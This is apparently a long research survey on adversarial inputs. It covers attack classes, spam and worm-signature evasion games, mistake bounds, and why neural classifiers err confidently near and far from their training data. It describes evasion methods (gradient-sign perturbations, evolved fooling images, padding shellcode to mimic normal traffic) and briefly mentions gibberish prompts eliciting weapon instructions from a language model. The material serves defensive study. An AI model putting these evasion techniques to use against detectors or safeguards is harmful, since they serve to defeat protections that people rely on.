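# The space of unconstrained adversarial inputs and the limits of learning from finite attack data

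## Input spaces, attack classes and the argument stated

An adversarial input is an input that an attacker chooses in order to make a machine-learning system err. The system may be a classifier that sorts pictures, or a language model that answers whatever a user types. The attacker works only through the input, for example by putting stickers on a stop sign so that a car's camera misreads it. Defenders often respond by collecting such inputs and training the system to handle them correctly. It is much less clear that this helps against attacks that nobody has collected yet. Hamm and Mehra (2017) argued in *Machine vs Machine* that the space of possible attacks is so large that a defender can hardly learn it from a finite number of examples.

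### Pictures and texts as vectors

A neural network computes with numbers, so a picture must first be converted into a list of numbers. Each picture in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is grey and has 28 by 28 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 255. Listed in a fixed order, these brightness values form a vector of 784 numbers. A colour picture needs three numbers per pixel. According to Krizhevsky's home page for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, each picture of 32 by 32 pixels is stored as 3,072 bytes, with all the red values first, then the green, then the blue, row by row.

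A program splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary.

The input space is the set of all inputs a system can accept. Each position in an input multiplies the size of this space by the number of values the position can take. For example, each additional pixel with 256 possible values multiplies the number of possible images by 256.

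| Input | Positions | Values per position | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey picture, 28 by 28 | 784 | 256 | 256^784, about 10^1888 |
| Colour picture, 32 by 32 | 3,072 | 256 | 256^3072, about 10^7398 |
| Colour picture, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 256 | about 10^362,507 |
| Text of 100 tokens | 100 | 100,000 | 10^500 |

Including all shorter texts would raise the last figure by about 0.001%. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) made similar counts for several well-known networks in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*. For BERT, a language model that reads up to 512 tokens, they calculated 2^7680 possible inputs, or roughly 10^2312. Hamm and Mehra use real vectors, of which there are infinitely many, but a computer rounds them, and the finite counts are large enough for the argument. A defender with a trillion stored attack pictures would have 10^12 of the 10^1888 possible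 pictures.

Most of the input space contains no training examples, and real pictures fill only a very small part of it. Researchers commonly assume that these pictures lie on or near a surface, called the data manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

### Three attackers

The rules set for an attacker determine how much of the input space the attacker may use. Researchers use several sets of rules, and the names for them overlap.

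A norm-bounded attacker receives a real input x and may submit only a vector z within a fixed distance η of it, so that ‖z − x‖ ≤ η. Under the maximum norm, the most common choice, no single pixel may change by more than η. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, justifies the bound as a way to get labels, not to keep attacks unnoticed. Scoring a classifier on a new picture requires knowing the right answer, and paying people to label every attack picture is slow and expensive. A new picture that lies close enough to a labelled one can be given the same label. Goodfellow would prefer to test on the whole space if there were a way to label it.

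The bound still leaves a very large number of permitted inputs. Hamm and Mehra scale brightness from −1 to 1, and their smallest bound is 0.1, which allows a shift of 12 grey levels up or down. A fully black pixel can only get brighter, so it has 13 possible values, and every other pixel has at least as many. Each 784-pixel picture of a digit therefore has at least 13^784 permitted variants, or about 10^873.

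An unrestricted attacker may use inputs any distance from real data, as long as people can still tell clearly what they are. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest on these terms. An attacker wins by submitting any picture that a panel of human judges unanimously calls a bird and the model confidently calls a bicycle, or the other way round. The picture may be a rotated photograph or one the attacker found by trial and error. The paper calls these attackers "unconstrained", which causes much of the confusion because the contest rules exclude every ambiguous picture. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines "unrestricted" more narrowly, requiring that the attacker start from a real picture and that people hardly perceive the result as modified.

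From here on, an unconstrained attacker is one who may submit any vector of the right dimension, including one that doesn't resemble anything recognisable. This attacker can use every norm-bounded attack and every unrestricted one. A defence that held against unconstrained attackers would therefore hold against the others too, but a defence that held against the others might still fail against an unconstrained attacker.

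In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for these attackers in real products, using a finer scale of five classes. A thief with a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition can hold anything in front of the camera, and so is nearly unconstrained. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop or re-film the picture to get past a copyright detector, but viewers must still be able to follow the fight. A spammer can write a message from scratch, provided it carries the advertisement. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case of an attacker who needs the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original, yet most research on defences dealt with small, bounded changes.

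### Single attacks, methods and classes

The word "attack" covers things of very different size. One doctored picture of a seven is a single attack. A recipe for making such pictures is an attack method. The fast gradient sign method, an early and cheap one, works out for every pixel whether a brighter or a darker value would make the classifier's answer worse, and then moves all pixels by the same step in the harmful direction:

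z = x + η · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(g(x), y))

Here g is the classifier, y is the correct label, and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. For a given classifier and step size, the method turns each clean picture into exactly one altered picture. A different classifier gives a different gradient, so the method produces different pictures.

An attack class is the set of all inputs, or of all procedures for making them, that a defence has to withstand. Hamm and Mehra work with two. One contains attacks that follow the gradient, as above. The other contains every alteration that a small neural network of fixed design could make to a picture, whatever its internal weights, so that the number of weights gives a rough idea of how big the class is. Against a given class, the defender looks for the classifier settings u that do best in the worst case:

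min over u of max over Z of f(u, Z)

where Z runs over all the doctored versions of the data that the class permits and f is the average loss. A large class makes the inner search hard, and with it the training. A small class leaves out the worst attacks, and the finished defence then fails against attacks from outside it. Hamm and Mehra think this trade-off is probably inevitable.

In practice, a defender usually has an adversarial dataset, which is a finite collection of adversarial inputs, rather than a whole attack class. The defender usually uses this dataset for adversarial training, in which the model trains on the inputs with their correct labels. In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) give the example of a cat picture altered so that the model classifies it as a vulture. The defender trains the model on the altered picture with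 the label "cat". According to Goodfellow and Papernot, a model trained on fast one-step alterations usually resists new ones of the same kind, but slower methods that take many steps usually still fool it.

### Ordinary generalisation, and what an attacker does to it

Machine learning normally relies on the assumption that training and test examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come independently from the same source.

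Suppose a classifier errs on 11% of 10,000 test pictures it never saw in training. If future pictures come from the same source, its error rate on a long run of them will almost certainly lie within one percentage point of 11%. That margin depends on the number of test pictures, not on the size of the input space.

Goodfellow explains that an attacker breaks the assumption in two ways. The inputs no longer come from the same source, because the attacker looks for unusual ones. They also stop being independent, because an attacker who finds one misclassified input can send it repeatedly. Repetition works even with ordinary inputs. The classifier in the example gets about 1,100 test pictures wrong, and an attacker who keeps resubmitting one of them raises the classifier's error rate to 100%.

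Test results are also less informative than before. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) argue in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that a tester who finds n failures knows that at least n exist, while a security guarantee needs some assurance that there are at most n.

Whether a defender can learn from attack data depends largely on who moves first. If the attacker settles on a procedure without regard to the defender's model, that procedure defines a distribution of inputs, as Gilmer and colleagues point out. The defender can then train on samples from it and generalise in the ordinary way. Goodfellow's example is the text CAPTCHA, the distorted letters that websites used to keep out automated visitors. Its designers, who were trying to fool the machine, had to commit to their distortions first, and neural networks learned to read them. In an adaptive attack, the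 attacker studies the finished defence and designs the attack against it. If the defender retrains, the attacker adjusts, so there is never a fixed distribution to sample from. Goodfellow considers this the main reason the problem remained unsolved.

### The argument in premises

The case against learning from attack data can now be set out in four steps.

1. Every vector of the right size is a candidate. In Hamm and Mehra's words, "any real vector of the given input size is potentially an adversarial sample".
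2. The defender sees only finitely many adversarial inputs.
3. The attacker chooses the next input, and may choose it after studying the defence.
4. So good results on the collected inputs do not carry over to the next attack.

Hamm and Mehra state the conclusion more mildly, calling it "difficult" to learn the attack class from finitely many examples and generalise to future attacks. They give this as a reason for studying two smaller classes instead. The third premise comes from their game, in which the attacker knows the classifier's parameters. Their experiments fit the conclusion, since classifiers trained on one round of attacks often failed against the next. Goodfellow and Papernot had made a similar point earlier that year. They wrote that a robust model must produce good outputs for every possible input, and that existing models worked well on only a very small fraction of inputs.

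The argument needs both a vast input space and an attacker who chooses freely within it, because together they let the attacker use inputs the defender has not checked. A door lock with a four-digit code has only 10,000 possible inputs, so its maker can try every one, and a burglar gains nothing by choosing among them. If the space is vast but the attacker only draws from a fixed distribution, the calculation about test pictures still holds.

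Even then, the argument still has to show that a system's behaviour on the inputs the defender has inspected reveals little about its behaviour on the rest. For some systems it reveals a great deal. If a program only checks whether a picture's average brightness exceeds a threshold, its behaviour on new pictures is predictable, however many pictures there are. Counting inputs cannot establish how closely trained neural networks resemble this program, because that depends on the networks themselves.

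### What "potentially" leaves open

The size of the input space sets an upper limit on the number of inputs a model can misclassify, but it doesn't determine how many the model does misclassify. Goodfellow's definition also allows for inputs that cause no error, because it defines an adversarial example as an input that the attacker intends the model to misclassify, even if the attempt fails. If only successful attempts counted, every model would have an error rate of 100% on adversarial examples by definition.

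For most input vectors, it is not obvious what would count as an error. An image made by choosing the brightness of all 784 pixels at random will almost certainly look like static, but a digit classifier with ten possible answers must still name a digit. Human labellers usually supply the correct answers for pictures, but they cannot assign a digit to static. Goodfellow and Papernot compare this to compilers, which have undefined behaviour for some inputs. They conclude that anyone who wants to verify a model must first define its legal inputs, meaning those it ought to classify correctly.

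One remedy is to let the model abstain, or decline to classify an input. In the bird-or-bicycle contest, a model may abstain on any adversarial input as long as it correctly classifies at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures.

In other applications, the correct response follows from the task, even when the input is meaningless. A phone unlocked by face recognition should stay locked when shown static, because static is not its owner's face. Gilmer and colleagues mention recordings that people cannot understand but that voice assistants take as commands; the assistant should ignore them. For such systems, every vector in the input space has a correct answer, and it is nearly always "no". A system that refuses by default gets almost all of them right, but an attacker needs only one input that it wrongly accepts. With a language model, people can judge the output instead. If a string of gibberish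 gets the model to produce instructions for making a weapon, the attack has succeeded.

### Fifty thousand pictures

If learning from attack data fails where learning from photographs succeeds, the size of the input space cannot be the whole reason. CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training pictures in ten categories, including cats, frogs and trucks, which is a tiny fraction of the 10^7398 possible pictures. Yet Krizhevsky reports that an early neural network trained on these pictures and altered copies of them misclassified only 11% of the 10,000 test pictures, whereas random guessing would misclassify 90%.

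## 2004 to 2010: spam filters and worm signatures

Spammers change their messages once a filter starts to catch them, whereas the photographs in CIFAR-10 stay the same no matter how many classifiers people train on them. Computer security researchers were therefore dealing with attackers who respond to a defence about a decade before adversarial pictures became a research topic.

### Spam filtering as a game

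*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. In the game, messages change because of the filter, whereas existing learning methods dealt with drift in email vocabulary that had other causes. The filter's owner loses a little when spam gets through and much more when the filter blocks a legitimate message. The spammer gains from every spam that arrives but loses something with each alteration, and so gives up on a message when the alterations needed to disguise it would outweigh the gain from delivery. This spammer is much more restricted than an unconstrained attacker.

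The filter in their experiments was naive Bayes, then the standard method for spam. It gives a message x the score

score(x) = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

where each xᵢ records whether a particular word occurs. Words that are commoner in spam raise the score, words that are commoner in legitimate mail lower it, and the filter blocks a message whose score exceeds a threshold. A spammer who knows the word scores can work out the cheapest set of changes that brings a message below the threshold.

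Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the same list. In the simplest version, the spammer could only add words, and at most 20. The filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the spammer reacted and all 481 afterwards.

They then built a filter that takes the spammer's reaction into account. When a message x′ arrives, this filter considers every original spam x that the spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

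P(x′ observed | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x with A(x) = x′

Here A is the spammer's best method of disguise. The new filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail. The ordinary filter had missed 94 spam messages without any attack. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the new one missed 164.

Dalvi and colleagues calculated the spammer's disguises from the spammer's costs and aims, so their new filter covered the whole attack class without training on any examples of it. A defender who knows the attacker's procedure can cover a class this way even when it is far too big to collect.

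Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows the original filter completely but is unaware of the new one, and that each side knows all the other's costs. Such knowledge is hard to get. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the classifier perfectly. They also gave efficient methods for reverse-engineering linear classifiers, which include naive Bayes, so a spammer may not need perfect knowledge. The defender still has to guess the spammer's costs and methods.

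The filter also achieved this success in a single round in which the defender moved last. When Dalvi and colleagues simulated more rounds, with the two sides taking turns, the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The spammer added the words most typical of legitimate mail, and the retrained filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. Once the spammer stopped using them, they counted as legitimate again, and the spammer went back to them a round later. The filter that anticipated the spammer did better than the ordinary one in every round, but neither side found a strategy it could keep. Thirteen years later, Dritsoula et al. (2017) still described finding the best classifier against an adaptive attacker with realistic aims as an open problem.

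### Worms that change their bytes

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network. Defenders look for worms with signatures, which are rules that flag traffic containing certain byte patterns. *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) presented a system that automatically generates signatures, each made of several separate byte strings. These signatures matched even polymorphic worms, which vary their content with every copy.

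A year later, Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) pointed out that such systems had faced only opponents who did not adapt. Nobody had yet widely deployed automatic signature generation, so worm authors had no reason to disguise their programs, and every copy of a given worm looked nearly the same.

The effectiveness of signatures against attackers who did adapt depended on how much they could vary their disguises. Song, Locasto and colleagues (2007) tried to measure this in *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode*. Shellcode is machine code that an intruder injects into a running program. Disguised shellcode contains a decoder, typically 30 to 50 bytes long, which restores the rest. Song and colleagues studied the decoder because it has to run without being decoded first, which makes it the hardest part to disguise.

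Song and colleagues treated each string of n bytes as a point in n-dimensional space, as others do with the pixels of an image. The string "ab", for example, becomes the point (97, 98), because computers store "a" as 97 and "b" as 98. The disguises that a tool produces then form a cloud of points, which the researchers measured in two ways.

The first measure, variation strength, is the width of the cloud. It is the average of √λᵢ over all n dimensions, where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Geometrically, this is the average spread along the axes of an ellipsoid fitted to the cloud.

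Propagation strength, the other measure, is the typical distance between two strings from the same tool. For strings x and y this distance is

δ(x, y) = min over r of ‖x − rot(y, r)‖ / (‖x‖ + ‖y‖)

where rot(y, r) moves the bytes of y round by r places. The minimum keeps a simple shift from counting as a real difference. Song and colleagues averaged δ over all pairs and reduced the result in proportion to the number of bytes that never changed.

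The score is the product of the two measures divided by the same product for random strings, so random strings score 1.00. Six tools scored between 0.07 and 0.91, based on 10,000 strings from each. Random strings limited to the lower half of the byte range scored 0.50.

A tool can score high and still produce output that is easy to recognise. One of the six, CLET, scored 0.63, yet every decoder it produced contained the same nine-byte sequence. A defender who found that sequence in a few samples could catch all the others, however widely they were scattered. In a longer version of the paper, Song and colleagues (2009) revised the scores to between 0.08 and 0.96. They called the measure "at best, an approximation", because machine instructions vary in length and do not fit neatly into a space of this kind.

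The constant sequences differed from tool to tool, so a signature learned from one tool would not match the output of another. This is direct evidence that a detector trained on known attacks can miss unseen ones. The failure comes from differences between the tools, so it would occur even if each tool could produce only a few hundred strings.

### Two million strings out of 2^80

Song and colleagues also asked how much of the space attackers could use in principle. They searched the 2^80 possible ten-byte strings for ones that behave somewhat like decoders. Their program started from about 45,000 known strings, altered and recombined them, ran the results in an emulator, and kept those that repeatedly modified memory close to themselves. After several weeks it had found about two million, with no sign of running out. They concluded that such strings both span and saturate the space.

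The search does not support such a strong conclusion. The space contains 2^80 strings, or about 1.2 × 10^24, so two million is roughly one in 600,000 trillion. The program looked mostly near strings it already had, so these are not a random sample and cannot be used to estimate what share of the whole space behaves this way. The test was also weaker than the real task, because it only checked whether a string modified nearby memory, whereas a working decoder has to restore a particular program correctly.

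The other evidence for saturation was statistical. On average, the strings lay near the centre of the space, their bytes varied about as much as random bytes, and a plot of all their three-byte combinations looked full. A small and simple set can have the same properties, such as the set of all ten-byte strings whose bytes add up to a multiple of 256. Any nine of the bytes can have any values, so the averages, the spread and the three-byte combinations are exactly those of random strings. Yet only one string in 256 belongs to the set, and a few lines of code can recognise every member.

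Song and colleagues put the number of potential signatures for 30-byte decoders at about 2^240. They compared this with an estimated 2^80 atoms in the universe and wrote that defenders would run out of atoms first. The usual estimate is about 10^80 atoms, which is more than 2^240 (about 10^72). The results section of the 2009 version omits the comparison. The counting method is a bigger problem than this error, since decoders of 34 bytes or more would still outnumber the atoms. The method gives every string its own signature, but a signature that fixes nine consecutive bytes of a 30-byte string and leaves the other 21 free covers 2^168 strings. The number of signatures a defender needs therefore depends on what the malicious strings have in common.

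### Counting forced mistakes

Learning theorists can study this problem with the mistake-bound model, which puts no limit on how the attacker chooses examples. The attacker presents one example at a time. The learner predicts its label, then sees the correct label and may revise its rule. The mistake bound is the largest number of errors the attacker can force. For the best possible deterministic learner, theorists call this number the Littlestone dimension.

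In *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (2008), Venkataraman, Blum and Song applied the model to worms. They assumed that the true signature is a list of n tokens (short byte patterns) and that a string is malicious exactly when it contains all of them. The attacker hides the real tokens among decoys. Suppose the signature requires "aaaa" and "bbbb". The attacker also puts "cccc" and "dddd" into the malicious strings, having chosen them to be just as rare in normal traffic. The learner then cannot tell whether the signature requires "aaaa" or "cccc".

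If each of the n real tokens belongs to a group of r tokens that look equally plausible, there are r^n possible signatures. With n = 5 and r = 100 (one real token and 99 decoys per group), there are 10^10. The number of mistakes the attacker can force depends on which errors the defender tolerates.

| Errors the defender tolerates | Mistakes the attacker can force | With n = 5 and r = 100 |
|---|---|---|
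| Both kinds | at least n log₂ r | about 33 |
| Missed attacks only | at least n(r − 1) | 495 |
| False alarms only | at least r^n − 1 | 9,999,999,999 |

The 33 comes from repeated halving, which is why the logarithm has base 2. The attacker sends a string containing half the tokens of one group and all the tokens of the other four. If the filter flags the string, the attacker labels it harmless, which places the real token in the missing half. If the filter passes it, the attacker labels it malicious, which places the real token in the half that was present. The filter is wrong in both cases, and each mistake rules out half the candidates in that group. The attacker can choose the label after the prediction because a deterministic filter's predictions can be worked out in advance, so some fixed signature would have produced the same sequence of errors. Since 100 does not halve evenly, this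 simple strategy guarantees only six mistakes per group, or 30 in all. According to Venkataraman and colleagues, randomising the filter helps by at most a factor of two, which lowers their bound to an average of about 17 mistakes.

A defender who can never block legitimate traffic has to be more cautious. The filter may flag a string only if every remaining candidate signature would flag it, so at first it requires all 500 tokens. The attacker sends a malicious string with one decoy left out. The filter misses it and learns only that this one token was a decoy. It has 495 decoys to eliminate this way.

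The last row is much worse because each harmless string rules out so few candidates. A filter that must never miss an attack has to flag every string that matches any remaining candidate. The attacker can send a harmless string containing one token from each group, and the false alarm rules out only one combination out of ten billion. If the filter can tolerate t missed attacks, the bound falls to r^(n/(t+1)) − 1, which is 99,999 for t = 1 and 99 for t = 4.

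### Why the number is finite

Venkataraman and colleagues present these results as limits on what signature learning can do. Even 33 mistakes may well be too many, because worms spread almost exponentially at first and each missed copy can infect another machine before the defender updates the filter. *On the Convergence Rates of Learning-based Signature Generation Schemes* (2019) models this race between a spreading worm and a defender who learns from captured samples.

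A message of 1,000 bytes can take about 10^2408 forms, but that figure does not appear in the bounds on the number of mistakes. The Winnow learning algorithm makes at most about n(log r + log n) mistakes when both kinds of error are allowed, or roughly 45 in the example, which is tiny compared with the size of the input space. The first three premises of the case against learning from attack data all hold here, yet the defender learns the signature after a few dozen errors, so the conclusion does not follow from those premises alone.

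Venkataraman and colleagues give three reasons why the bounds are finite. Every mistake gives the learner information, the learner can change its rule, and the attacker cannot change the true signature. If any of these conditions fails, the learner may never converge. If a worm's author switches to a different software flaw, the worm has a new signature and the count of mistakes starts again. In the repeated spam game, the spammer's best choice of words depended on the latest filter, so the learner had no fixed rule to find.

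Song and colleagues mention research on signatures that describe the flaw a worm exploits. Such a signature covers every input that exploits the flaw, not just one worm's version, so it remains valid however the attacker rewrites the worm, until someone repairs the flaw.

The model also assumes that the learner always receives correct labels and that the true signature is among its candidates. The first assumption is plausible if the defender can run suspicious input on a monitored machine and watch what happens. The second is more demanding, but earlier research on worms had found byte patterns that stay the same from copy to copy, which gives the defender some reason to expect that the signature is a short list of tokens. A defender of an image classifier has no comparable list of features that every harmful picture must contain.

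### Attacks that resemble normal traffic

The bounds in the table assume that the filter must classify every possible string correctly, including harmless strings that no real program would send. A practical filter needs to be right only about attacks and real traffic. Venkataraman and colleagues show that this weaker requirement makes the problem easier when attacks differ clearly from real traffic.

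They measure the overlap by d, the fraction of the real tokens that appear together in normal traffic. If a signature has ten tokens and normal messages contain five of them at once, d is 0.5. For filters that add up token weights and compare the sum with a threshold, as naive Bayes does, the lower bound becomes log r / log(1/d). With five tokens and r = 100, the bound is about 21 if four of the tokens appear together in normal traffic, and about 3 if they appear only one at a time.

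Some attacks contain very little that distinguishes them from ordinary traffic. According to Song and colleagues, the exploit in the Slammer worm contained essentially one telltale byte, with the value 4. A filter that blocked every message containing that byte would also block much ordinary traffic.

### Modelling normal traffic instead

Song and colleagues concluded that defenders should model normal traffic and treat everything else as suspect. They argued that a site's ordinary traffic is fairly regular, while attacks can take almost any form. The defender would no longer need to anticipate new attacks, because they would differ from the site's usual traffic. This approach is appealing against an unconstrained attacker because most of the input space looks nothing like normal data.

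The 2009 version of the paper calls even a false alarm rate of 0.1% potentially unusable, because on a fast network it would mean hundreds of alerts per second. If one message in a million is an attack and the detector catches every attack, that rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms for each real attack. Song and colleagues suggest sending unusual messages to a closely monitored copy of the server, which checks them before they can do harm. A false alarm then delays a legitimate request instead of blocking it.

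An attacker can also imitate normal traffic. Some detectors of the time modelled only how often each byte value occurs, so they accepted any rearrangement of a normal message's bytes, including many strings that no legitimate program would produce. In a simulation, Song and colleagues padded malicious strings with harmless bytes until their byte frequencies were close enough to those of the target's traffic. They gave their program the correct frequencies, which a real attacker would have to estimate. They therefore recommended keeping the model of normal traffic secret or randomising it. More detailed models are harder to imitate, but they need more data on normal traffic and raise more alarms when legitimate users do something new.

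Sommer and Paxson (2010) took a more sceptical view of such detectors in *Outside the Closed World*. The "closed world" is the assumption that anything outside the known examples must belong to the other class, so unfamiliar traffic counts as an attack. A Stanford University lecture summarises their advice as reducing the system's scope, preferring classification to outlier detection, and giving analysts enough information to check alerts quickly. Builders should also understand what their detector can and cannot find, and why. A narrower task makes normal behaviour easier to describe and leaves fewer kinds of attack to consider. However, classification requires examples of attacks as well as normal traffic, so a defender who follows this advice again depends on attacks that have already been collected.

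## 2013 to 2019: how neural networks behave away from their training data

A detector that models normal traffic flags unfamiliar input, but an ordinary image classifier assigns one of its known labels to any image, even static. Researchers had to find such classifiers' errors by experiment, and from 2013 on they found them on inputs very close to real pictures and on inputs very far from them.

### Errors next to real pictures

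Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for errors close to pictures that a network classified correctly. Given a picture x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest alteration r that makes the network f answer l:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

An exact solution is hard to compute, so they used a standard optimisation method to find an approximate one. The method worked for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. The networks included AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The alterations that fooled AlexNet averaged 0.0065 of the brightness range, or less than two of the 256 levels.

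Random changes to an input do far less harm than deliberate ones. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced its accuracy to zero.

The altered pictures also caused some errors in networks they were not designed for. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set in half and trained a network on each half. The second network misclassified 5.9% of test pictures altered to fool the first, compared with 2.1% of unaltered ones. When the researchers enlarged the alterations to 0.1 of the brightness range, its error rate rose to 43%. With random noise of the same size, the error rate was 2.7%.

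Szegedy and colleagues could not explain how a network that classifies new pictures so well can also misclassify inputs very close to nearly all of them. They suggested that these inputs are extremely improbable but lie close to every picture, much as there are rational numbers close to every real number. If so, a defender's collection of attacks might be little more than a set of isolated points.

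### Small changes that add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed a different explanation. A linear classifier multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every pixel by ε, always in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically shift the total by only εm√n if all the weights are equally large. Deliberate changes are therefore √n times as effective, which is 28 times for a 784-pixel digit and 388 times for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

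Neural networks are not linear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected networks to share the weakness of linear models, and devised the fast gradient sign method to exploit it. When the method changed pixels by a quarter of the brightness range, the error rate of a linear classifier that separated 3s and 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures.

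On this account the errors fill broad regions, so an attacker who moves far enough in a harmful direction doesn't have to hit a precise spot. Networks trained on the same task also learn similar weights, which would explain why the same pictures fool several of them. Attackers can therefore use their own network to prepare pictures that fool someone else's. It also means that attacks have something in common that a defender can learn.

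The choice of training examples matters a great deal, however. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, which still misclassified 86% to 90% of deliberately altered digits. A network trained on deliberately altered digits misclassified 17.9% of new ones made by the same method.

Linearity and high dimension are not enough to produce such errors; whether small harmful changes exist also depends on how the classes differ. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) gives a counterexample with two artificial classes of 100 by 100 images. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class separates them perfectly. The usual procedure for making an adversarial example turns an image of one class into a genuine image of the other, so the classifier's new label is correct.

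### Confident labels for static

Classifiers usually convert their class scores f₁, …, f_K into percentages, called confidences:

confidence in class k = exp(f_k) / [exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)]

The confidences add up to 100%, so a digit classifier with no preference gives each of the ten digits 10%.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave a digit classifier 10,000 inputs of random noise and counted any confidence above 50% as an error. The network made this error on 98.35% of the inputs, with an average confidence of 92.8%. However, the noise came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two thirds of its values lay outside the 0 to 1 range of real pixels. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used smoothed noise within the valid range. On this noise, the highest confidence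 averaged 46% for their digit classifier and 82.5% for their CIFAR-10 classifier.

An attacker usually wants a particular answer, which plain noise may not produce. Of the digit classifier's errors on noise, 45.3% were 5s and none were 8s. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) obtained specific answers with an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps those classified with higher confidence. Starting from static, the algorithm needed fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognisable images that their network classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

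The ImageNet network was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence over the 1,000 categories was only 21.59%, although it reached 99% for 45 of them. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved formulas that draw regular patterns, instead of changing individual pixels, the median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Some of these images contained a feature of the category, such as a baseball's red stitching on a white background, without looking like the object itself.

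Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to how a classifier divides the whole input space among its classes. The region it assigns to "baseball" can be much larger than the part that pictures of baseballs occupy, so an input in that region can be far from the boundary with any other class and also far from any real picture.

### Adding the fooling images to the training set

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether a network can learn to reject such images. They added a category for images that had fooled the original network, trained a new network with that category included, and then evolved new images to fool it.

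This failed on MNIST. The new category started with 6,000 images and gained 1,000 in each later round, until it made up a quarter of the training set. After 15 rounds, evolution still produced unrecognisable images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

On ImageNet the same procedure worked much better. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images, about seven times the number in an ordinary category. Median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The new network also assigned to the new category 45 of 70 images from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolve recognisable pictures from the same kind of formula. It had seen no images like them in training, so it had learned something general about images produced by these formulas.

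The defence therefore succeeded in the larger input space, where an evolved ImageNet picture consists of 196,608 numbers, and failed in the smaller one, where a digit consists of only 784. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the data, because formula-drawn patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. The success was narrow, though, because the new attacks were made with the same method as the attack images used in training.

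Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network until it made no confident errors on random noise. An attacker could still fool it by starting from noise and taking a single step along the gradient.

### Why confidence grows with distance

Hein and colleagues proved that a common type of network becomes extremely confident far from its training data. These networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, so that ReLU(t) = max(0, t). Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region every class score is a linear formula, and the scores together are

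f(x) = Vx + a

where V has one row of slopes for each class.

As an input x is multiplied by a larger and larger number α, the point αx moves outwards in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot re-enter one it has left. Because there are only finitely many regions, the point eventually stays in one of them. From then on each score changes at a constant rate, so the score with the largest slope exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit, and the confidence in that class approaches 100%. The theorem holds for almost every x, provided that V never has two identical rows.

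A network with one input number and two classes, A and B, shows how this happens. Its scores are

f_A(x) = max(0, x) and f_B(x) = 2 · max(0, x − 3)

Suppose the training examples of A lie near 3 and those of B near 9.

| Input x | Score A | Score B | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0 | 0 | 50% each |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 95% for A |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 50% each |
| 9 | 9 | 12 | 95% for B |
| 20 | 20 | 34 | over 99.9999% for B |

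The network's confidence is highest at an input of 20, where it has no training examples. For negative inputs, both scores have slope zero, so the condition does not hold and the confidence stays at 50%.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values have a maximum. They scaled up noise images until an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1. When they moved the values back into the valid range, the confidence stayed above 95% for 99.9% of the images. This classifier is therefore overconfident far from real pictures even within the valid pixel range, although the theorem doesn't prove it.

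A radial basis function (RBF) network computes its scores from the distances between the input and stored training points. When the input is far from every stored point, all the scores are close to zero, so each class gets about the same confidence. The RBF network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested made no confident errors on random noise. They also found that RBF units generalise poorly, because each responds only near one point, and that deep networks of this kind are hard to train.

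### Training on noise

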